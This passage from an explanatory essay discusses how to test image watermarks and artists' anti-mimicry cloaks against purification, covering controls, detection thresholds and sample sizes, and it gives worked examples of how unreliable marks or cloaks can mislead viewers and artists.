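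Tests also need controls. Testers should run an unprotected copy through the same purifier, to separate removal of the signal from damage to the content, and try a simple filter, to see whether a generative model was needed. They should also repeat the original misuse without a purifier, a step missing from the UnGANable test.

Gowal and colleagues recommend testing watermarks with the same detection threshold for every edit, because a deployed detector has only one. Some earlier studies chose a new threshold for each edit, which made their watermarks look stronger. Gowal and colleagues also advise against testing each edit at a single strength, because a neural network may work after a quarter turn but fail after a rotation of a few degrees.

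Small tests can make a mark look more reliable than it is. If a mark survives on 20 pictures out of 20, the true survival rate could still be as low as 86%. It takes about 300 successes in a row to show that the rate is at least 99%, with the usual 95% confidence. Testers should also report results for each kind of user, because averages can hide large differences. The cloaks, for example, seemed to protect some artists far better than others.

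The EU code requires signatories to test their marks before release and regularly afterwards. Until regulators recognise a common benchmark, companies may use their own, and outside testers are optional. A company could therefore test only against weak purifiers and still report good results.

### When people feel protected

A missing flag can mislead people into taking an AI-generated picture for a real photograph. Suppose 30% of the pictures in a feed are AI-generated, and a detector flags only 60% of those because some generators add no mark and some marks get lost. If it flags no real photographs, 82 of every 100 pictures have no flag, and 12 of these are AI-generated. A reader who takes a missing flag as proof of a real photograph would be wrong about one time in seven.

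The harm to people who publish can be worse, because they can't take back the copies that others have saved. Suppose publishing is worth B to an artist and a successful forgery would cost them L. They believe that a cloak will stop a forger with probability p′, but the true probability is p. If they expect someone to try, they publish when B is greater than (1 − p′) · L. The cloak leads them into a loss when

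(1 − p′) · L < B < (1 − p) · L

For example, suppose the benefit of publishing is B = 2 and the loss if the cloak fails is L = 10. An artist who believes the cloak works 90% of the time publishes, because the expected loss of 1 is less than the benefit. If the cloak really works 30% of the time, the expected loss is 7, and the artist would have done better to keep the work offline.

The formula also implies that a weak cloak poses no risk to people who would publish without it. An illustrator who finds clients through an online portfolio may have to publish anyway, so they lose only some picture quality, and the cloak might put off a careless imitator. A weak cloak can hurt people who would otherwise have held back, such as a painter who would have shown a new series only in a gallery, or someone who would have kept their photographs private. Download counts don't distinguish between the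 two groups. Cloak makers could help both by stating, before anyone uses the cloak, which models they last tested it against, when, and how often it failed.
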